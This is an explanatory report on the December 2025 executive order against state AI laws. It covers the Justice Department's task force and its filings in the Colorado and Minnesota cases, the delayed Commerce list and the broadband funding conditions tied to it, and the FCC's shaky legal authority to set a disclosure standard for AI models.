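# Commerce, broadband funding, the FCC and the FTC in the December 2025 order against state AI laws

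## What the December 2025 order asks of each agency

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to curb state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. This one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave tasks to the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.

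Congress has passed no general law on AI, and states have been making their own. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes state lawmakers working on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Trump made three objections to such laws in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state that passed them. His only example of a law that pushes companies towards bias was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". Trump wanted Congress to replace the state laws with a single "minimally burdensome" national standard,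 and presented the order as a stopgap until it does.

### The tasks and their deadlines

| Section | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Evaluation of state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Policy Notice on broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
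| 5(b) | All agencies | Review of their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its evaluation |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Policy statement on deception and AI | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Proposal for a federal law | None |

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in a memo to all Justice Department staff titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Other members come from the department's senior offices and its Civil Division.

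Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws that conflict with the order's policy, along with laws that should go to the task force (the Commerce list). The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs, and laws that may force developers, or the businesses that deploy their models, to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment's protection of speech or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also name state laws that promote innovation, but this has no consequences for the states named.

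Section 5(a) ties the Commerce list to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program for states. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, must issue a Policy Notice setting conditions for the remaining money. States with onerous laws on the list are to lose their non-deployment funds, meaning BEAD money left over once network construction is paid for, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The notice must also link this condition to the grant by explaining how differing state AI laws threaten the building of broadband networks.

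Under section 5(b), every agency must review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may limit them to states without AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. A state that has such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

The FCC must open a proceeding to consider federal rules on what has to be reported and disclosed about AI models. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws, but the FCC could fully comply with the order without adopting one. The FTC chairman must issue a statement on how the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI models. The statement must explain when the ban overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs.

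Section 8 calls for a proposal to Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws but spare otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. The White House issued a legislative framework in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October.

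Much of what the order asks depends on the Commerce list. Referrals to the task force come from it. The Policy Notice excludes states by reference to the list, so without one it excludes no states. Agencies reviewing their other grants may use the list too, but they may also act on any law that the task force has challenged or that conflicts with the order's policy. The FCC's 90-day deadline runs from the list's publication, so the FCC has no deadline until Commerce publishes. If Commerce had published on 11 March 2026, the deadline would have been 9 June. Nothing in the order prevents the FCC's chairman from starting before the list is published.

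The FTC statement does not depend on any of this, because its 90-day deadline ran from the signing of the order. The task force can also challenge a state AI law that Commerce has never named, since section 3 covers state AI laws in general, "including, if appropriate," those on Commerce's list. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* instead treats identification and referral by Commerce as a necessary first step, before the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction.

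### Why the task force needs other agencies to supply law

The task force needs a legal ground to challenge a state law, because a court will not strike one down just for conflicting with the president's policy. Section 3 lists three grounds: that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that "existing Federal regulations" preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

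The commerce ground rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a burden on interstate commerce that clearly outweighs the local benefit. The task force can make this argument without any federal statute or agency rule, but it is hard to win. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, points out that Colorado's law applied equally to companies inside and outside the state. A challenger would have to show that the law's burdens outweigh the state's interest in protecting residents, and courts have tended to give states wide latitude on that question. Trump also objects to laws that reach across state borders, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down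 a California law merely because it affected how farmers in other states did business.

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above contrary state law. Congress can displace state rules by saying so in a statute. Where it has not, a court may still find conflict preemption, either because nobody can obey both laws or because the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Suppose a federal rule required AI developers to keep a certain report confidential while a state law required them to publish it. The state law would be preempted because no developer could comply with both.

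Federal regulations can preempt state laws if Congress gave the agency power to issue them, but an executive order alone cannot. The president can direct how officials use their existing powers, and can sometimes use powers that Congress has delegated to the presidency, but Trump cited no statute that allows a president to set aside state AI laws. AlgeriaTech cites a March 2026 analysis in which the law firm Ropes & Gray argued that Congress has enacted no AI statute that could preempt the state laws, and that an executive order cannot substitute for one. JD Supra contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, through which Congress set uniform national rules. Here the executive branch is seeking uniformity through lawsuits and coordination among agencies.

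A preemption claim, the second ground in section 3, is only as strong as the federal law behind it, and there was very little federal law on AI when Trump signed the order. Sections 6 and 7 are best read as attempts to provide some. An FCC disclosure rule would be new federal law, if Congress has given the FCC enough power to make it. The FTC statement would only interpret a statute already in force, and a court could accept or reject that interpretation. The Commerce list can help the task force choose which state laws to challenge, but it does not support a preemption claim, because an official opinion that a state law is onerous gives a judge no federal rule to apply.

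### What the Justice Department has filed

The department's known filings against state AI laws, up to early December 2026, concern Colorado and Minnesota. In both cases, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued first and the department then supported its suit.

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Developers and deployers had to meet disclosure and reporting duties and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning differential treatment or impact that disfavors people based on characteristics such as race or sex. The law exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court docket, xAI sued on 9 April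 with six constitutional claims, including claims based on free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection.

On 24 April the United States asked to join the case, and the judge agreed the same day. The Justice Department (2026) announced a single ground, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The department argued in its complaint that companies facing liability for unequal results would adjust their systems by race and sex to remove the disparities, so a law against discrimination would itself produce discriminatory treatment. It objected to the diversity exemption for a similar reason. This ground also had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the Attorney General certifies its public importance. The judge let the department in on that basis.

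The equal protection argument falls under the third category in section 3, "otherwise unlawful". It does not depend on any action by Commerce, the FCC or the FTC. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention those agencies or the task force, and it quotes the heads of the Civil Rights Division and the Civil Division. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reports that Axios asked whether the filing was part of the work on the Commerce list and got no immediate answer.

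The case then stopped before any argument on the merits. On 27 April the court, at the parties' request, barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until it had ruled on an injunction request that xAI had yet to file. That request is not due until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the rules to implement the law. Meanwhile the legislature replaced the law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the original as already repealed by July. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, drops mandatory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027. The wiki's dates for the court filings do not match the docket, so its summary of the bill may also be unreliable. As of 16 November 2026, the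 docket showed no injunction request from xAI and no ruling on the equal protection argument, so no judge had decided whether the only state law Trump named in the order was valid.

Minnesota's law bars operators of websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" pictures, which means generating realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original. It took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, solely on First Amendment grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without becoming a party. Stanley Woodward signed it as Associate Attorney General, a post that carries the role of vice chair of the task force.

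The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* gives the fullest account of the department's argument. The department cited federal statutes that address the same harms, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a complaint. It argued that federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, covers only images made without consent. Minnesota's law has no such limits and, in the department's example, could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also cited Trump's executive orders and warned states against "excessive measures". Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* also notes that the department did not ask the judge to grant the injunction.

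This comes close to a preemption argument because it compares a state law with narrower federal ones. But neither account reports a claim that the federal statutes displace Minnesota's law, and neither mentions the Commerce list, an FCC standard or the FTC's theory about truthful outputs. The FTC comes up only as the agency that enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

It is impossible to tell whether the filing made any difference. The trial judge refused the injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's constitutional claim was likely to succeed. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues. The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a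 CBS Minnesota report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The Justice Department has also backed AI companies in cases where it did not challenge a state AI law. In June it moved to dismiss a Clean Air Act suit over gas turbines at an xAI data center (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In September it supported OpenAI in a copyright case about AI training (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Besides the task force that challenges state laws, the department has another that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

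## The list of "onerous" state laws and the broadband money tied to it

Commerce missed the 11 March 2026 deadline for both its list of onerous state laws and the Policy Notice, which would deny broadband money to states on the list. It had still not published the list by 22 June. No reliable report of publication followed, so the list was probably still unpublished in early December. The Policy Notice had not appeared by the end of September. The delay has kept non-deployment funds from every state, including states with no AI laws.

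### Which laws belong on the list

An onerous law must conflict with the order's policy, which is one sentence long. In the Federal Register, that sentence commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". It doesn't specify how large a cost makes a law onerous, or whether a benefit to residents can justify the cost. The Secretary of Commerce could defend listing two or three laws or dozens. A conservative commentary, The Daily Signal's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, notes that the effect on federalism will depend on such vague terms.

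The list must include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, however the Secretary reads "onerous". Trump suggested that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might do this by forcing models to produce false results. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) identified laws on bias testing and impact assessments as likely targets. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, disputed Trump's reading of Colorado's law, arguing that it covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and that none of its requirements appeared to dictate an untruthful output. A strict reading of the order's wording on truthful outputs might cover few laws.

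The other required category is laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosure. Likely candidates are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which both impose safety and transparency duties on developers of the most advanced models. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name, but the signed version does not mention it. Bullock thought this lowered the chance that such laws would become targets from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Listing either law on this ground would require the Secretary to take a position on a constitutional question that only a court can settle.

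The list could also include child safety laws. Bullock points out that the exemption for these laws covers only the proposal to Congress, not the task force's lawsuits or the funding restrictions. ZwillGen had described child safety laws as exempt from the preemption effort.

In February 2026 two House Republicans, Gabe Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put three laws from their states on the list: Colorado's AI law, New York's RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which makes employers assess AI hiring tools for unequal effects on different groups. Many of their objections concerned cost and reach. They cited an estimate that Colorado's law could eliminate 40,000 jobs by 2030, and argued that the RAISE Act would make New York a de facto national regulator. Those are reasons to call a law onerous, but they are unrelated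 to truthful outputs or unconstitutional disclosure. Local Law 144 also fits poorly because section 4 covers "State AI laws" and this is a city ordinance. The Colorado request is now out of date because the legislature has replaced that law.

A judge would give the list itself little weight, since it is only the Secretary's opinion. If Commerce also gathered evidence of what the laws cost businesses in other states, the task force could use that evidence in a dormant Commerce Clause case, where the size of the burden matters. But the order does not require Commerce to gather it, and the Justice Department went to court over the Colorado and Minnesota laws without a list.

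Commerce missed the 11 March deadline for publishing the list. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had not completed or announced either the list or the Policy Notice. On 22 June, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote that Commerce "has yet to publish" either one, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF). Some websites wrongly state that Commerce published the list on 11 March. They include Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) and AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, which says the list includes Colorado's law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a California law on disclosing training data. The error may have started with articles written before the deadline, such as one in which S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that publication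 was expected by 11 March.

### Where the $21 billion came from

Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. In June 2023 NTIA divided the $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories, under a formula based largely on how many unserved locations each had. The states hold competitions to award the money as subgrants to internet providers, which build the networks.

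In June 2025 NTIA restructured the program through what the administration calls its "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms. It dropped many Biden-era requirements and withdrew approval for all spending other than network construction. It also ended the program's preference for fiber-optic cable and told states to favor the cheapest option, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Construction then needed only about half of the program's money, leaving roughly $21 billion.

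The order cites 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)-(f), the part of the BEAD statute that covers states' proposals and the permitted uses of the money. A document from the California Public Utilities Commission lists seven uses. Two cover construction, in areas with no broadband and in areas with poor broadband. States may also connect community institutions such as schools and libraries, collect data and draw maps, equip apartment buildings, and run programs that help people get online. The seventh is any other use that NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals. This last category gives NTIA wide discretion over what states may buy, but it does not obviously allow the agency to exclude a state because of a law on another subject.

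### Whether Commerce can attach the condition

Trump told Commerce to withhold the money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", conceding that the law may allow less than he wants. If NTIA concluded that it had no power to exclude states over their AI laws, it could issue a notice that excluded none and still comply with the order. Either way, a listed state would keep its construction money.

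The basic argument against the condition, as Bullock sets it out, is that Congress fixed a formula for dividing the money and never authorized NTIA to withhold a state's share for an unrelated purpose. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, made the same objection at a House hearing in June 2026, saying Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026).

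The administration replies that the purposes are related, which it has to show in the Policy Notice. Arielle Roth, who heads NTIA, told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". This argument has some merit, because AI services may increase demand for fast connections, and a law that held back AI might then weaken the case for building networks. But the connection is much weaker for a rule that developers must publish safety plans. Bullock found the argument hard to take seriously, since such rules would not significantly affect an internet provider's ability to build.

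The closest precedent concerns immigration. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, the Transportation Department required all its grant recipients to cooperate in enforcing federal immigration law. States sued, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes and had acted arbitrarily, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act's general standards for agency decisions. The court also ruled that the department had violated the Spending Clause, the source of Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money. The Supreme Court has read that clause to require that conditions be clear, relate to the program's purpose and stop short of coercion.

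States would face two extra obstacles in a BEAD case. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes it much harder to claim that NTIA acted arbitrarily. The BEAD statute also requires courts to uphold NTIA's decisions in suits under that statute unless the decisions result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could try to avoid this rule by arguing that a suit challenging NTIA for exceeding its powers is not "under" the statute. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but the exception is narrow.

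According to Bullock, "no one knows for sure" whether the condition is lawful, though he gave states at least a decent chance of winning. The states have the better argument about what Congress authorized, but Commerce has the procedural advantage. The threat could also pressure states without a ruling, because a lawsuit might delay a state's money for years. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, two commentators Bullock quotes, expected this pressure to fall hardest on small conservative states with large rural populations, while California and New York could afford to forgo the money.

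Congress declined to create such a condition in 2025. In June, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a pause on state AI laws to the budget bill, with BEAD money as the incentive. Under the final drafts, a state would have put its BEAD funding at risk only if it chose to take a share of $500 million in new money. The Senate rejected the pause by 99 votes to 1, as the WLF paper recounts. Trump's order threatens states that have accepted nothing new, without a statute to support it. The failed proposal suggests that supporters of the idea thought they needed legislation, though a court might give it little weight because it does not settle what Congress meant in 2021.

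### The delays

On 6 March, five days before the deadline, Roth announced that NTIA needed more time to review comments on how states should use the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). States were waiting for both guidance on permitted uses and the Policy Notice on AI laws. In April, Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee to expect a plan for the funds "over the next two months". On 30 June, Roth promised the guidance "this summer" and told the House hearing that there was "no final decision" on the Policy Notice.

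In September, NTIA opened another construction round. It invited proposals for newly identified locations without service and put off other uses to "subsequent guidance". A day later, the agency said that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). NTIA also called its September document a policy notice, but it is not the one Trump ordered, and Roll Call mentions no AI condition in it. The new round could still weaken Trump's threat because it draws on the same $21 billion, and Commerce could not withhold money as non-deployment funding if a state spends it on construction.

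Members of both parties have complained about the wait. In April Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers (2026), and Senator Tammy Baldwin wrote to Roth that the delay was holding up more than $300 million for their state, over a quarter of its $1.05 billion allocation. In September six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked NTIA to tell states which uses it would approve. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) covered their letter and noted that the Policy Notice had not come out. Some lawmakers had feared that Commerce would return the money to the Treasury, but Lutnick promised in February to spend it as the statute provides.

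### What California could lose

The CPUC, which runs California's BEAD program, announced a plan to secure up to $1.86 billion for the state. The construction award that NTIA approved is $1.42 billion. If Commerce put a California law on the list, the state could lose the difference:

$1.86 billion − $1.42 billion = $0.44 billion

That is about $440 million, or 24% of the allocation. The loss could be smaller, because California might spend part of the remainder on the new construction round. The amount at risk grew by $160 million during NTIA's review, because money cut from construction became money that Commerce could withhold over an AI law. According to Fierce Network, California's December 2025 proposal put construction at $1.58 billion and covered 338,564 locations, while the approved version covers 270,571.

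California is already in a dispute with NTIA over conditions on the $1.42 billion, and this dispute is the closest thing to a test of an AI condition. In November 2025 NTIA added Condition 50 to its BEAD grants. A state that accepts the money must stop enforcing certain broadband rules against the providers that receive it, including price limits and net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat all websites and apps equally. The ban covers a provider's business across the whole state, including areas that BEAD doesn't fund. It lasts 14 years and extends to laws the state has yet to pass, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

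Consumer advocates wanted California to refuse the money or fight the condition. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than eleven times the award. Van Schewick (2026) argued in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that the state could get the money without the condition if it went to court first.

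California instead accepted the money and disputed the terms. In a letter of 2 November 2026, the CPUC reserved the right to challenge them and argued that it could not waive its duties under state law or bind California's other enforcement authorities. It also said it would sign contracts with providers only if and when the disagreements were resolved, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their territory.

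NTIA replied that the terms of the award were "the entire agreement" and that the letter did not change them. Neenan (2026) writes in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration was not giving California's concerns much weight. Van Schewick thought the letter preserved California's arguments but did not change the terms. None of these accounts reports a court ruling on Condition 50.

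The dispute shows how hard it is for states to turn down federal money. California was the last state to accept its BEAD award, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026), and it did so despite having the country's strongest net neutrality law. An AI condition would be harder for NTIA to defend than one on net neutrality or prices, because those rules at least apply to the companies building the networks. It would also leave states fewer options. California could take its construction award and argue about the terms afterwards, but under section 5(a) a listed state would be ineligible from the start and would probably have to sue or change its law to get the money.

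### Other federal grants

Section 5(b), which tells every agency to review its discretionary grants, could reach far more money. According to Bullock, the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Each program has its own statute, so a court would have to consider them one at a time. Bullock expected most of the grants to be out of reach because Congress never contemplated withholding them over AI laws, but thought that some statutes might let an agency refuse money for almost any reason. States could also argue that withholding these grants violates the Administrative Procedure Act. That argument is much harder to make about BEAD, which has an exemption from the Act that does not cover other programs.

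The order does not require agencies to publish these reviews, so a state might first learn of an AI condition when it reads the terms of a grant. The state might then qualify by agreeing not to enforce its law, an option section 5(a) does not offer. Such an agreement would suspend the law much as an injunction would, but the task force would not have to persuade a judge that the law was invalid.

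## The FCC and a federal disclosure standard for AI models

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, promised in December 2025 to begin the proceeding that section 6 of the order requires, but had probably not done so a year later. Commerce's delay gives Carr an excuse, because the 90-day period for beginning it starts only when Commerce publishes its list. Even after publication, the FCC would probably lack authority over AI models, because its powers come from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers communications services.

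### What section 6 requires

The chairman only has to open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a standard, so Carr could comply by issuing a notice of inquiry. The FCC uses these notices to ask for comment before it proposes any rule, and they bind no one. Section 6 does not specify what developers would have to report, or to whom.

The day after Trump signed the order, Carr announced on X that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Five days later he told a Senate committee, "We're going to initiate a proceeding. We're open-minded on where that goes." FedScoop's report on the hearing, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order to ban* (2025), wrongly counted the 90 days from the order itself, which would have put the deadline in March 2026.

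The evidence that Carr has not started a proceeding is indirect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the order, the White House's legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. It does not mention an FCC proceeding, which would have been an obvious item to include if one had begun.

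### The September 2025 inquiries

The FCC asked about state AI laws on 30 September 2025, more than two months before the order. It was following the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on the agency to evaluate whether those laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act. The FCC's questions appear in two documents about building networks, neither of which proposes a disclosure standard.

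One is a notice of inquiry on wireline networks, which run over cable or fiber. Most of it concerns the permits and fees that companies face when they lay cable along public roads. Paragraph 53 is a catch-all request for other examples of state obstruction. In it, the FCC (2025) asked only whether it should consider whether "state or local laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications service.

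In the other document, the FCC proposed rules on wireless networks. According to Bonner and Tate in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*, the agency asked how AI tools improve wireless service and how state AI rules hinder this. It also invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt state AI rules, which suggests that it did not yet have a settled theory.

Both documents rely on section 253 of the Communications Act. Section 253(a) bars state and local requirements that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. Under the FCC's test, a requirement has that effect if it materially limits a company's ability to compete on fair terms. Section 253(b) exempts competitively neutral rules that are necessary for purposes such as public safety and consumer protection. If the FCC finds a violation after giving notice and taking comments,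 section 253(d) directs it to block enforcement of the rule.

The wireless document also cites section 332(c)(7), which has similar wording but covers only state and local control over where companies put towers, antennas and other wireless equipment. It is hard to see how this section could apply to a law about what AI developers disclose.

The FCC has used section 253 against exclusive local franchises, duplicate fees and bans on new construction. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's 2018 rulings on construction bans and on fees for small wireless antennas. These franchises, fees and bans all directly affected companies trying to offer telecommunications service.

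The wireline inquiry has since proceeded without the AI question. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) announced proposed rules that would presume a violation if a state or local government took more than 120 days over a permit, and would limit fees to the government's actual costs. The announcement does not mention AI, and the proposal itself, *Build America* (FCC, 2026), has no heading for it in the table of contents. There is still a small possibility that the FCC will take up AI requirements, because according to a footnote it was still evaluating complaints about "certain specific state and local government requirements" and might open preemption proceedings against them.

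Paragraph 53 also included questions about state rules that force carriers to keep old telephone services running. Carr acted on that subject in October 2026 by circulating a draft order against California rules that stop AT&T from shutting down its copper network, according to *FCC Targets California’s COLR Regs in New Order Circulated by Carr* (Hearn, 2026).

### What the industry and the states told the FCC

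INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, urged the FCC to use section 253 and to look at state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit automation. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, strongly supported the search for barriers to broadband. The Chamber's examples included AI that troubleshoots networks or handles customer service.

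These comments offer little support for a disclosure standard. They are about AI that telecommunications companies use in their own business, while section 6 is about AI models generally. INCOMPAS defended its proposal as one that "does not regulate AI models writ large", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed any preemption. Colorado's Philip Weiser led the group, which included the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah. Their filing, *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025), is dated 17 December, six days after the order, but responds to the September inquiry. They argued that the FCC had not defined AI, named any state law or identified any harm to telecommunications. They said states therefore could not tell which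 laws were at risk, and that a ruling on that basis would violate fair-notice rules.

They also warned that the FCC could end up stopping a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose brief cited cases invented by AI. Their warning addresses a broader claim than the FCC had made, because the agency asked only about laws that block telecommunications service, and disciplining a lawyer does not. The objection about notice is stronger, because a company or state reading paragraph 53 would have had no idea what rule to expect.

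The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made a similar case against preemption in both proceedings. In a joint wireline filing with two other groups, EPIC (2026) argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules, and that preemption would be unwise and unpopular.

### Whether the Communications Act covers AI models

The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A phone call fits this definition, but a chatbot does not, because it answers the user's question with text the model has generated. A chatbot is much closer to the Act's definition of an information service, which includes a capability for "generating" or "transforming" information via telecommunications.

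Section 253 protects only telecommunications services. Carr suggested in the autumn of 2025 that states might regulate "a portion of AI services" too heavily and that the FCC could step in, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Harold Feld of Public Knowledge replied that it "isn't even a close call". Feld pointed out that broadband is itself an information service under current law, so an AI model that people reach over broadband is even further from anything section 253 protects.

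Three court rulings bear on the question:

- **Tennessee v. FCC (2016).** The FCC had tried to override laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that restricted city-owned broadband networks. It relied on a statute that told it to encourage broadband by removing barriers to investment. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not clear enough to let the agency interfere between a state and its own cities. The ruling is only partly relevant to AI, since most state AI laws regulate private companies.
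- **Mozilla v. FCC (2019).** The FCC had classified broadband as an information service, repealed its net neutrality rules and barred states from writing their own. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules. It reasoned that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The court left the agency free to argue later that a particular state law conflicted with a valid federal policy.
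- **The Sixth Circuit's net neutrality ruling (2025).** The court struck down the FCC's attempt to restore its net neutrality rules, holding that broadband providers offer an information service. It also noted that everyone in the case agreed that websites and apps do. Nobody had asked the court to decide that point, and the case was not about AI, but it would be hard to explain why a search engine is an information service and a chatbot is not.

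*Mozilla* is the most damaging of the three to a disclosure standard. Under that ruling, if the FCC cannot regulate AI models, it cannot stop states from doing so either. The FCC could try to rely on its ancillary authority, an implied power to regulate matters closely tied to its duties under the Act. But it would have to identify a specific duty that it could not carry out properly without information from AI developers. The agency also can't count on courts to defer to its reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

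The FCC would have a stronger case against a state law that limited how phone companies use AI. If a state banned automated call routing, for example, a carrier might be able to show that the ban materially impaired its service. The FCC also already restricts AI-generated voices in robocalls, under a separate statute on telephone marketing. But authority over how phone networks use AI does not give the FCC authority over the companies that develop the models.

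Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, called the agency's authority over AI "dubious at best" in September 2025. Olivia Trusty, a Republican commissioner, has said she is open to examining whether state AI rules interfere with the FCC's work. Carr may therefore have the votes for a standard, but the FCC would still need legal authority to adopt one.

### From an inquiry to a binding rule

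A federal disclosure standard would have to go through several stages:

1. The FCC may begin with a notice of inquiry. This would satisfy section 6, but the agency can skip it.
2. It publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which describes the rule, cites the legal authority for it and invites comments and replies.
3. The commissioners vote on a final order that responds to the main objections. The White House budget office would probably also have to approve the standard, because federal law requires its approval when an agency collects the same information from ten or more companies or people.
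4. Opponents have 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, which can suspend the rule while it considers the case.

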